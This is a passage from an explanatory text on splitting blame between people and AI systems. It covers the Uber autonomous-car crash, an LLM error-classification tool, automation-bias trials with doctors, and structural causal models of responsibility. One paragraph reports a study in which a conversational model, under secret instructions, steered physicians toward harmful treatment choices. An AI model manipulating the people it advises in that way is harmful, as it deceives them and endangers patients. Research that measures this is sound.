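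| 0.02 | | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as traveling along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was crossing the road, but after most of these changes the system treated her as a new, stationary object. It also had no provision for a pedestrian whose goal was to cross outside a crosswalk.

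By the time the system predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the system neither braked nor warned the operator. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

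The car also had Volvo's own system for detecting pedestrians, warning the driver and braking automatically. That system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

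Streaming records show a television programme playing on the operator's account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators she had been attending to a tablet used for noting events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

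### What the Board and the prosecutors concluded

The NTSB determines a "probable cause" without assigning blame. In this crash, it was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also lists three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the decline in monitoring that tends to occur when an automated system seldom fails. It attributes all three to a poor safety culture. It adds that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

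This statement mentions neither the discarded positions nor the delayed braking, which appear elsewhere in the report as risks that Uber did not manage adequately. The reasoning is that an experimental system will have failures, so the safety of a road test depends on what backs the system up. Uber had weakened that backup about five months before the crash by going from two operators per car to one, while other companies such as GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. It had also caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

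The "but for" test does not produce the Board's ranking. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would the braking system that Uber had disabled, if Volvo's simulations are right.

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. So no criminal court had to decide whether the company's failures had caused the death, as the Paris courts had to in the flight 447 case.

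### Five methods applied to the same facts

The simplest root-cause method is to ask "why?" repeatedly, by custom five times. Two analysts could do this correctly and produce different chains:

| Question | Starting from the operator | Starting from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit Herzberg? | The operator did not brake | The system did not brake |
| Why not? | She was looking down | It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited |
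| Why? | She had become complacent about a system that seldom needed her | It had discarded her earlier positions and could not predict her path |
| Why did nothing make up for this? | Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos | Uber had disabled Volvo's braking without fully replacing it |
| Why? | Uber had no formal safety plan | Uber had no formal safety plan |

An analyst who stopped after the second answer would blame either a person or a program, but by the fifth answer both chains lead to the company. A third chain could start from Herzberg and lead to the brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway and was removed by the city after the crash. Any true answer to the previous question counts as a cause, and the method has no rule for when to stop. A single chain also cannot show that two conditions were both needed.

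Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight methods on this crash, including four more elaborate ones, in a 2019 *Safety Science* paper, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They wanted to recommend one for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. They worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, which affects several of their results.

A **fault tree** has the accident at the top and breaks it down into the events that produced it. An AND gate joins events that were all needed, and an OR gate joins events of which any one was enough. From the finished tree the analyst derives *cut sets*, combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. Since this accident had already happened, Stanton and colleagues used only AND gates. Their tree has three main branches:

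collision = (Herzberg crosses there) AND (automatic braking is off) AND (the operator reacts too late)

Each branch counts as a cause under the "but for" test. The tree also includes the reasons for each event, such as long shifts alone in the car, but does not extend to regulators.

The tree uses an AND gate to connect the late reaction to the phone, the absence of a warning and the operator's duty to monitor Uber's tablet. Read strictly, the gate means that the late reaction required all three, so she would have reacted in time without a tablet to monitor. The final report makes that unlikely, since she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes and it was displaying nothing that required a response.

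The **Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)** came from aviation. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. The analyst sorts failures into fixed categories at four levels. Stanton and colleagues filled them in as follows:

| Level | Failures entered |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Herzberg does not use the crossing; the operator loses awareness of the road; she allegedly watches a programme |
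| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Volvo's system is off; the software misclassifies Herzberg; the median looks like a crossing; its signs are unlit; Herzberg is intoxicated; the operator has competing tasks |
| Supervision | The operator has too many tasks; Uber's plans overlook risky behaviour by drivers |
| Organisational influences | Uber fails to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme |

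In this method, a failure counts as a cause if it fits one of the categories. The standard version stops at the organisation, so it leaves out Arizona's regulators, although some newer versions add a level for government. For joint errors, the bottom level, unsafe acts, matters more because it covers only people's actions. It lists three human failures and no machine failure. The software was steering the car and controlling its brakes, but its mistakes appear only as part of the "technological environment" in which people acted.

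**AcciMap**, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, covers a wider system. The analyst lists the actors at each level, from the equipment up to government, then draws arrows to connect their decisions, actions and omissions. For the Uber crash, Stanton and colleagues found 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events across eight levels. Their map includes Arizona's governor, who encouraged Uber to test there after California had revoked its cars' registrations, and the lack of international standards for testing automated cars. Anything an actor did or failed to do can count as a cause if it influenced events. The analysis stops at the top of the hierarchy, but the analyst decides which actors to include. The arrows don't show how strong each influence was.

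**STAMP** (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson published in 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of a system should keep the level below it within safe limits, which requires feedback on whether its controls are working. The causes are missing or inadequate controls, poorly executed controls, and missing or misleading feedback. **CAST** (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying this model to a past accident. The analyst identifies the hazards, maps the control structure, and examines what each controller did, what information it had, and what picture of the situation made its action seem right. The analysis continues up to the highest level that had a duty to control the risk.

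Using CAST, Stanton and colleagues found failures at every level, mainly of control and less often of feedback. The final report would probably shift that balance toward feedback, because the operator received no signal when the one-second delay began and supervisors seldom watched the videos from the cameras in the cars.

CAST is also well suited to analyzing the relationship between the software and the operator. Uber's design relied on the operator to brake during the delay but gave her no signal that it had begun. Even an operator who was watching the road but trusted the system to alert her to danger would have had 0.2 seconds to react. This is close to an interaction fault, but not a pure one, because the operator was breaking Uber's rule against phones.

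### Do analysts find what their method looks for?

The main objection to root-cause methods is that analysts find the kind of cause their method directs them to look for. The comparison supports this objection. Government appears in the AcciMap and the CAST analysis but not in the fault tree or HFACS, and differences between analysts cannot explain this because the same team did all four.

The study did not have several teams apply the same method independently. Stanton and colleagues report that most of the methods have "scant, if any, information about reliability and validity", where reliability means that different analysts, or the same analyst at different times, get the same result. They expect fixed categories like those of HFACS to improve agreement, and consider AcciMap's dependence on the analyst's judgment a weakness. Without such a test, it is hard to know how many of the 39 items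 in the AcciMap another team would have found.

They still recommend AcciMap, which performed best overall on their criteria. They rated the methods using their own judgment, and one set of criteria was Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen. AcciMap, which Rasmussen developed, covered six of the seven, more than any other method, and they concede that this is perhaps no surprise. A comparison based on a different theory of accidents might have favoured a different method.

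A method also cannot correct the facts it starts with. Stanton and colleagues describe the road as dark and unlit, but the NTSB found that five of the six streetlights near the scene were working. In a test at night, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Stanton and colleagues also write that the software called for emergency braking but that this failed because Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's system to avoid an erratic ride. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber introduced the one-second delay in its own software because of false alarms, and separately disabled Volvo's system because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands. A repair that removed the delay would therefore not have restored Volvo's braking.

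Defenders of the broader methods reply that the purpose of the analysis is to find more causes. Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, want to shift attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences "that were necessary for the collision to occur". If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would have worked alone with the same software and still received no warning. Uber instead restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking on, removed the delay and made the software keep track of an object's past positions. It also installed cameras that trigger a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could make all these changes without deciding which failure was the main cause.

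This is a good argument for breadth when the aim is prevention. It is weaker for error attribution, because calling an influence "necessary" means claiming the crash would not have happened without it, and that claim needs its own evidence. Volvo's simulations provide some evidence for the disabled braking, and the NTSB's reaction-time calculation does for the distracted operator. Stanton and colleagues offer nothing comparable for the missing international standards. Such standards might have required a second operator, or might have contained nothing relevant to this crash.

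### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where an automated system fails and the blame falls on a human who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Flight 447 is one of the cases she discusses.

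The criminal proceedings in Tempe fit the first part of this claim, since prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the nearest human. The Board's report fits less well. The Board gave her distraction as the probable cause, but much of its analysis concerns Uber and the regulators, and none of its six recommendations is addressed to operators.

The claim that Vasquez had limited control is harder to defend. She had a clear view, working brakes and enough time. Her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and phone use was grounds for dismissal. Nothing in the car misled her about the road ahead, whereas the pilots of flight 447 faced contradictory instruments.

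She had little control over the conditions that made inattention likely. Uber had assigned her alone to watch a system that seldom needed help, on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber of complacency for dropping the second operator when everything seemed to be going well. Uber also knew of the 18 earlier phone cases, which gave it a reason to check the videos more often.

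Vasquez made a serious mistake herself, so she did not simply take the blame for the machine's. Elish's term applies better to the difference between her treatment and Uber's. Both contributed to the death and had reason to know of the danger, but only Vasquez was convicted. Experiments such as those in a later case can test whether ordinary people would divide the blame the same way.

### When software does the classifying

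An analyst with hundreds of incident reports may want software to do the first sorting. *G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for human errors at Chinese nuclear power plants. It gives a language model a series of nine questions from an industry guideline, such as whether the person acted intentionally, whether they were aware of the consequences, and whether a procedure existed and was correct. The answers lead to one of seven labels, including violation, negligence and management deficiency. A final step checks that the label follows from the answers and corrects it if it doesn't.

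Xiao and colleagues collected 266 short reports, and an expert labelled 30 of them. The best version of G-SHARE matched the expert on 25 (83.3%), only two more than a program would match by labelling every report a violation (23, or 76.7%). G-SHARE identified every violation but none of the three management deficiencies. It labelled two of those as violations and the third as insufficient knowledge, so in all three cases it attributed to the worker what the expert had attributed to the organisation. It labelled 262 of the 266 reports as violations, whereas a version with less detailed instructions labelled 144 that way.

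Xiao and colleagues explain that when a report only implies that a procedure was defective, the model tends to explain the error in terms of the operator instead. The guideline itself makes this easy because it assigns the label "violation" if a procedure existed and was correct. In their worked example, the procedure counts as correct because the report identifies no defect in it, so a report that omits a defect can lead to the same label as a report about a sound procedure.

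Three management deficiencies are too few to estimate how often this happens. The 30 labelled reports also came disproportionately from cases where earlier models or rules had given conflicting or uncertain results, so they may not represent the rest. The study doesn't show how many of the 262 violations were correct. But the mechanism would matter even if the error rate were low, because it biases the results in one direction.

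The reports contained about 30 to 120 Chinese characters each. A report of that length on the Tempe crash might mention that the operator was looking at her phone, that Uber prohibited this, and that the car hit a pedestrian. It would leave out the removal of the second operator, the 18 earlier phone cases and the one-second delay. The nine questions would probably lead to the label "violation", and none of the seven labels stands for a fault in the machine.

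## Doctors with AI advice: measuring how many errors the advice causes

The NTSB could estimate how an attentive operator would have reacted in Tempe, but nobody could observe it. Medicine has the same problem with any single patient. If a radiologist misses a tumour after an AI system has rated the scan as normal, nobody can observe whether she would have found it without the AI.

As with the bank's clerks, researchers can measure the average effect of advice by randomly choosing which doctors or cases get it. This makes the doctors about equally skilled and the cases about equally hard with and without advice. But advice that causes many errors and corrects slightly more can have the same average effect as advice that causes none and corrects a few.

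### Eight possible outcomes

Each case involves three answers that can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations: the doctor's answer without advice, the AI's answer, and the doctor's final answer with advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) collected all three from 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions without advice, then saw an AI assistant's answer with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could then change the first answer. The counts below are derived from the paper's totals for the 736 decisions.

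| Physician alone | AI | Physician with AI | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Agreement on the right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | New error despite right advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Wrong advice resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Induced error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Repair |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Missed repair |
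| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Both wrong at first, physician recovers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Common error |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but 128 final answers were still wrong. Of these, 17 were *induced errors*, in which the physician had the right answer but gave it up after seeing wrong advice. Another 61 were *missed repairs*, which the advice could have prevented but did not. In the 44 *common errors*, neither the physician nor the AI had the right answer, a problem discussed in a later case.

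Missed repairs were therefore the largest group. If the physicians had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128, but they would have lost the 31 right answers they kept despite wrong advice.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. AI did improve physicians' results in a later trial by Goh and colleagues on patient care and in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues on diagnosis, but neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. Missed repairs may help explain these results, but average scores can't show how many correct suggestions the physicians turned down.

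### What two error rates leave open

Suppose a hospital knows only that doctors get 20 of 100 cases wrong without advice and 15 of the same 100 wrong with it. The advice has reduced errors by five. Let *b* be the number of cases that are wrong both ways. Then the advice induced 15 − *b* errors and repaired 20 − *b*. Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 15, many histories fit:

| Wrong both ways (*b*) | Induced by the advice | Repaired by the advice |
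|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 20 |

The advice caused none of the doctors' errors in the top row and all 15 of the errors they made with it in the bottom row. For a patient who suffered one of those 15 errors, the probability that the advice caused it could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Recruiting more doctors would make the figures of 20 and 15 more precise but would not determine *b*.

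The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made 215 errors alone and 128 with the AI. These totals show only that between 0 and 128 right answers turned wrong. Pairing each physician's answers with and without the AI shows that 23 did.

Knowing when the AI was wrong also helps limit the estimate of how many errors its advice caused. If the AI was wrong in only four of the hospital's 100 cases, and right advice never causes an error, then its advice caused at most four errors. The assumption about right advice is reasonable but not certain, because the first table shows six new errors after right advice.

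### Reading the same case twice

The obvious way to find *b* is to have the same doctor handle the same case with and without advice. Chanda and colleagues did this in one sitting. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* did it in one day, with 42 orthopaedic physicians and 40 cases.

This design shows which answers changed, but something other than the advice may have changed them. A doctor may notice her own mistake when she returns to a question, and Chanda and colleagues concede that they cannot separate this from the effect of the AI. Doctors corrected none of the 44 wrong answers for which the AI was also wrong. This offers some reassurance, because if a second look alone fixed many errors, it would probably have fixed a few of these. However, these may have been the hardest questions, and the wrong advice may have discouraged doctors from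 reconsidering. Recording a first answer could also make a doctor stick to it more than she would in a clinic where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

A longer gap between readings, or *washout period*, gives doctors time to forget the case. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. Which reading came first was random. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 diagnoses were wrong without the AI but right with it, and the reverse was true for 32. The AI's benefit did not differ significantly between the first and second periods, which is some evidence against a large carry-over effect.

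Pathologists do not always agree with themselves, so some diagnoses will differ after a four-week washout for reasons unrelated to AI. The pathologist adopted a wrong suggestion in only 12 of the 32 losses, and the suggestion was right in at least 19 of the other 20. Right advice is unlikely to cause a wrong diagnosis, so most of the 32 losses were probably due to ordinary inconsistency. The same inconsistency probably explains some of the 477 repairs.

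The unaided readings also show that automation bias was less common than the final diagnoses alone would suggest. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 were induced errors.

That number is small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings. Even if they had been right without the AI's advice in all 26, they gave up a right diagnosis in 12 of the 38 readings where the AI contradicted one, or nearly a third. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who worked in a different specialty with a different kind of AI, gave up a similar share, 17 of 48.

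Chanda and colleagues examined whether the AI's citations could explain why physicians adopted its wrong answers. Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether the cited passages supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one passage supported the AI. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to the display of citations, rather than the physicians' judgement of them, because they think it made wrong answers look well founded. Their design does not establish this, since no group saw the answers without citations, and a physician who already found the AI convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Researchers would have to vary the citations at random to separate the two explanations, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

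### Giving wrong advice on purpose

An AI system that is good enough to use makes few errors, so a trial may have to be very large to include many cases in which its advice causes a doctor to make one. Some researchers therefore deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

In a well-known 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

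| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop in the first row may include the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 65% without any suggestions, wrong ones lowered their score by 45 points and right ones raised it by 15. The experiment cannot show the real split because the radiologists gave all these ratings with a suggestion in view.

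The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good system. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The figures could be too high or too low. Radiologists who notice many errors may become suspicious, whereas they might trust a tool that is wrong in only 2% of cases, like the one in the lung trial, and accept its rare mistakes. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

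A newer mammography experiment addresses omission errors, where readers miss something that the AI fails to flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, which suggests that they missed cancers partly because they searched less thoroughly, and not only because they deferred to the AI after seeing something suspicious. Fouillard and colleagues could not observe which of these happened with the pilot of flight 447.

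Qazi and colleagues extended the method to language models in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly split 44 physicians into two equal groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources, but for one group the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning, including their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for the group with the altered set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

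That difference is an average over all six cases. If the three unaltered recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. As in the mammography study, the comparison is between good advice and partly bad advice, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better without any AI.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a study with an unaided baseline. The researchers chose complex cases, on which their model was known to perform poorly, rather than planting errors. Each doctor treated four to six hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received advice for all but one, chosen at random. Without advice, doctors chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%), so a poor decision after poor advice could easily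 have been as poor without it. No doctor treated the same patient twice, so memory could not distort the results, but the researchers also could not compare a doctor's decisions on the same patient with and without advice.

The bounds become narrow when one of the two error rates is close to zero. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work with the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and one towards harmful ones. Physicians made harmful choices at 2% of the decision points under the first set and 49% under the second. The second set therefore induced harmful choices at between 47% of the decision points, if every choice in the 2% would have been harmful either way, and 49%, if none would have been. The cause is clear because the researchers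 changed only the instructions. This is an extreme case, and it measures the effect of deliberate manipulation, not of the ordinary mistakes of a model meant to help.

### What experience and training changed

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, more experienced radiologists were better at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, perhaps because right suggestions brought the less experienced radiologists up to the level of their seniors. But only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and even they misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

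In the lung trial, the four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points from the AI and the four senior ones gained 4.4. The juniors had more errors for the AI to correct. A hospital might therefore see both the largest benefit and the largest risk among its least experienced staff, which makes it hard to restrict AI advice to one group. Barrit and colleagues found that experience gave no clear protection against a deliberately misleading model, possibly because a conversational model can respond to a doctor's doubts, unlike a category on a mammogram.

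All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Relying too much, or relying at the wrong time

A doctor has only probabilities when she decides whether to follow an AI's advice, but the hindsight standard judges her by whether she accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard confuses following the AI too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker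 who knows how likely each side is to be right in each kind of case.

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, a doctor and an AI system disagree on every scan, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 sharp scans and 30% of the 50 blurred ones.

| Way of deciding | Follows the AI on sharp scans | Follows the AI on blurred scans | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 50 | 50 | 60 |
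| Ideal choice | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal choice, if required to follow the AI 60 times | 50 | 10 | 76 |
| The actual doctor | 40 | 20 | 64 |

Always following the doctor's own judgement would give only 40 right answers, so the best fixed rule gives 60. Knowing when to switch could add 20, for a total of 80. The doctor follows the AI 60 times, 10 more than she should. Even if she had chosen those 60 cases as well as possible, she would have got only 76 right. The four lost answers are her *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often overall. She actually gets 64 right, and the other 12 lost answers are her *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible gain, so here they are 4/20 = 20% and 12/20 = 60%.

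A warning to trust the AI less might recover the four, but a label that identified blurred scans could recover all 16.

Guo, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Most of the participants' loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the poor teamwork was partly a result of the researchers' choice of task.

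The ideal is hard to meet because it assumes a decision-maker who knows the probabilities exactly. When cases vary, researchers can only estimate these probabilities, and a real doctor might never see enough scans to learn them.

An induced error is not by itself evidence that the doctor was careless. In the example, even the ideal decision-maker gets 20 of the 100 scans wrong. Five of those errors are on sharp scans where she follows the AI although the doctor's own answer was right. The eight-way classification counts these five as induced errors because the advice caused them, but following it was the best decision anyone could have made with the information available.

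### When an update makes the doctor's knowledge out of date

A doctor deciding when to follow an AI system needs to know where it tends to fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call this knowledge a *mental model* of the system's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2019). They used an online game to study how people form this model. Workers decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on objects from an assembly line, and they earned four cents for accepting a right verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one.

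In one version, the AI was wrong only about small circles. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers did better when the pattern of errors was simple and consistent. When the AI was wrong in 85% of the cases that fit the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the right choice stayed near half.

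These workers learned the result of every decision immediately. Doctors may wait months, and even prompt results may not stop them from following wrong advice. In two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 223 doctors treated imaginary patients whom an AI system had classified as more or less likely to benefit from a new drug. The doctors then learned whether each patient had recovered, but they still often followed the system when the outcomes showed that its classifications were wrong, as Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian outlet Medical Insider.

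A doctor's accurate mental model of an AI system's errors can also become wrong when the system is updated. Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and is wrong on 20, all showing very small nodules. The doctor has learned this, so she reads those 20 herself and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. Reading alone, she is right on 80% of scans of any kind. The vendor then installs a version that reads small nodules perfectly but is wrong on 10 scans of patients with metal implants.

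| | AI's errors | Final errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, doctor knows its weak spot | 20 | 4 |
| New version, doctor relies on what she knew | 10 | 14 |
| New version, doctor knows the new weak spot | 10 | 2 |

The AI makes half as many errors, but the number of final errors more than triples, to 14. Eight are induced errors on implant scans that she would have read correctly alone, and two are common errors on such scans. The other four are missed repairs on small nodules, where she overrules the AI although it is now right. A trial of the old version would not have predicted any of these changes.

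Bansal and colleagues' companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), tests how compatible updates are with what users have learned. Compatibility depends on how many of the cases that the old version got right the new one still gets right. Standard training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. The paper proposes penalizing new errors during training, which may reduce the improvement in average accuracy.

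When the doctor accepts the AI's wrong answer on an implant scan, the error here is an interaction fault. The AI may have met a specification that required only higher average accuracy, and the doctor followed a rule that had served her patients well. It would be a model error if the vendor had promised that the new version would not fail on scans the old one read correctly. If the hospital had warned her about implant scans and she had ignored the warning, it would be largely a human error.

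Blame depends on who could have known about the new failures. The vendor could have run both versions on the same scans before release and listed every new failure. The hospital could have refused to install the update without such a list. The doctor could have discovered the change only by checking scans she had good reason to think were safe. If all she heard was that the new version was more accurate, she had even less reason to check them.

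## A simulated hospital ward and an essay-grading system: dividing responsibility with causal models

Trials can show how many errors a kind of advice causes, but not whether it caused one particular error. A *structural causal model* can give a probability for the single case. It is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, some of them hidden, so an investigator can change one variable and calculate what would have followed. Computer scientists have used such models to divide responsibility between people and AI systems, for example in essay grading and on a simulated hospital ward where a clinician and an AI treat a patient together. To do these calculations, someone has to supply an equation for how the person behaves.

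### Computing one counterfactual

The bank's loan decision needs three variables, each equal to 1 or 0. *C* is 1 if the applicant meets the bank's conditions, *M* is 1 if the system recommends approval, and *D* is 1 if the clerk grants the loan. *M* depends on *C*, and *D* depends on both. Hidden conditions also matter. On 10% of files the system misreads the income and gives the wrong recommendation. For self-employed applicants who meet the conditions, the clerk's behaviour varies from file to file:

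- On 60% of files, the clerk follows the recommendation.
- On 30%, the clerk opens the invoices and grants the loan, whatever the recommendation.
- On 10%, the clerk refuses because there is no salary on file, whatever the recommendation.

The record shows that the carpenter met the conditions, the system recommended refusal and the clerk refused, so *C* = 1, *M* = 0 and *D* = 0. Would the clerk have granted the loan if the system had recommended approval? The standard method for answering this, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps.

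1. *Infer the hidden conditions.* The system must have misread the file. The clerk can't have opened the invoices, because the carpenter would then have got his loan. Either the clerk followed the recommendation, which was 60% likely beforehand, or the clerk would have refused anyway, which was 10% likely. Given the refusal, these probabilities become 0.6/0.7 = 86% and 0.1/0.7 = 14%.
2. *Change one variable.* Set *M* to 1 and keep the clerk's hidden behaviour as inferred.
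3. *Recompute.* A clerk who follows the recommendation now grants the loan, and a clerk who refuses regardless still refuses. The probability of a loan is 86%.

In a trial, clerks who saw the right recommendation would grant 90% of such loans. The carpenter's figure is lower because his refusal is evidence about how the clerk was behaving.

The equations also contain an assumption that no trial could establish. A trial would find that clerks grant 90% of these loans after a right recommendation and 30% after a wrong one. But some clerks may open the invoices only after a "do not approve", and otherwise refuse anyone without a salary. A right recommendation would lead such a clerk to the wrong decision. If clerks behave this way on 10% of files, follow the recommendation on 70% and always open the invoices on 20%, the trial results are the same. But the carpenter would then have been certain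 to get his loan after a right recommendation, because only a clerk who followed the recommendation could have refused him. Depending on how common this behaviour is, the probability that a right recommendation would have got him the loan can be anything from 86% to 100%.

### Degrees of responsibility, blame and shares

The "but for" test only sorts conditions into causes and non-causes. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern instead assign degrees of responsibility. A party's degree is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's action alone. If no set of changes would make the action decisive, the degree is 0. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive and has degree 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has degree 1/6.

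This distinguishes the two ways in which the carpenter's two faults could combine:

| Joint error | Other changes needed first | Degree of each fault |
|---|---|---|
| The system counts his income as zero, and the clerk fails to correct it. Either party could have prevented the refusal. | 0 | 1 |
| The system counts his income as zero, and the clerk independently enters the wrong loan type. Both had to act differently. | 1 | 1/2 |

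The degrees add up to 2 in the first row and 1 in the second, so they are not shares of a total. They also can't rank the system and the clerk, since both faults have the same degree in each row.

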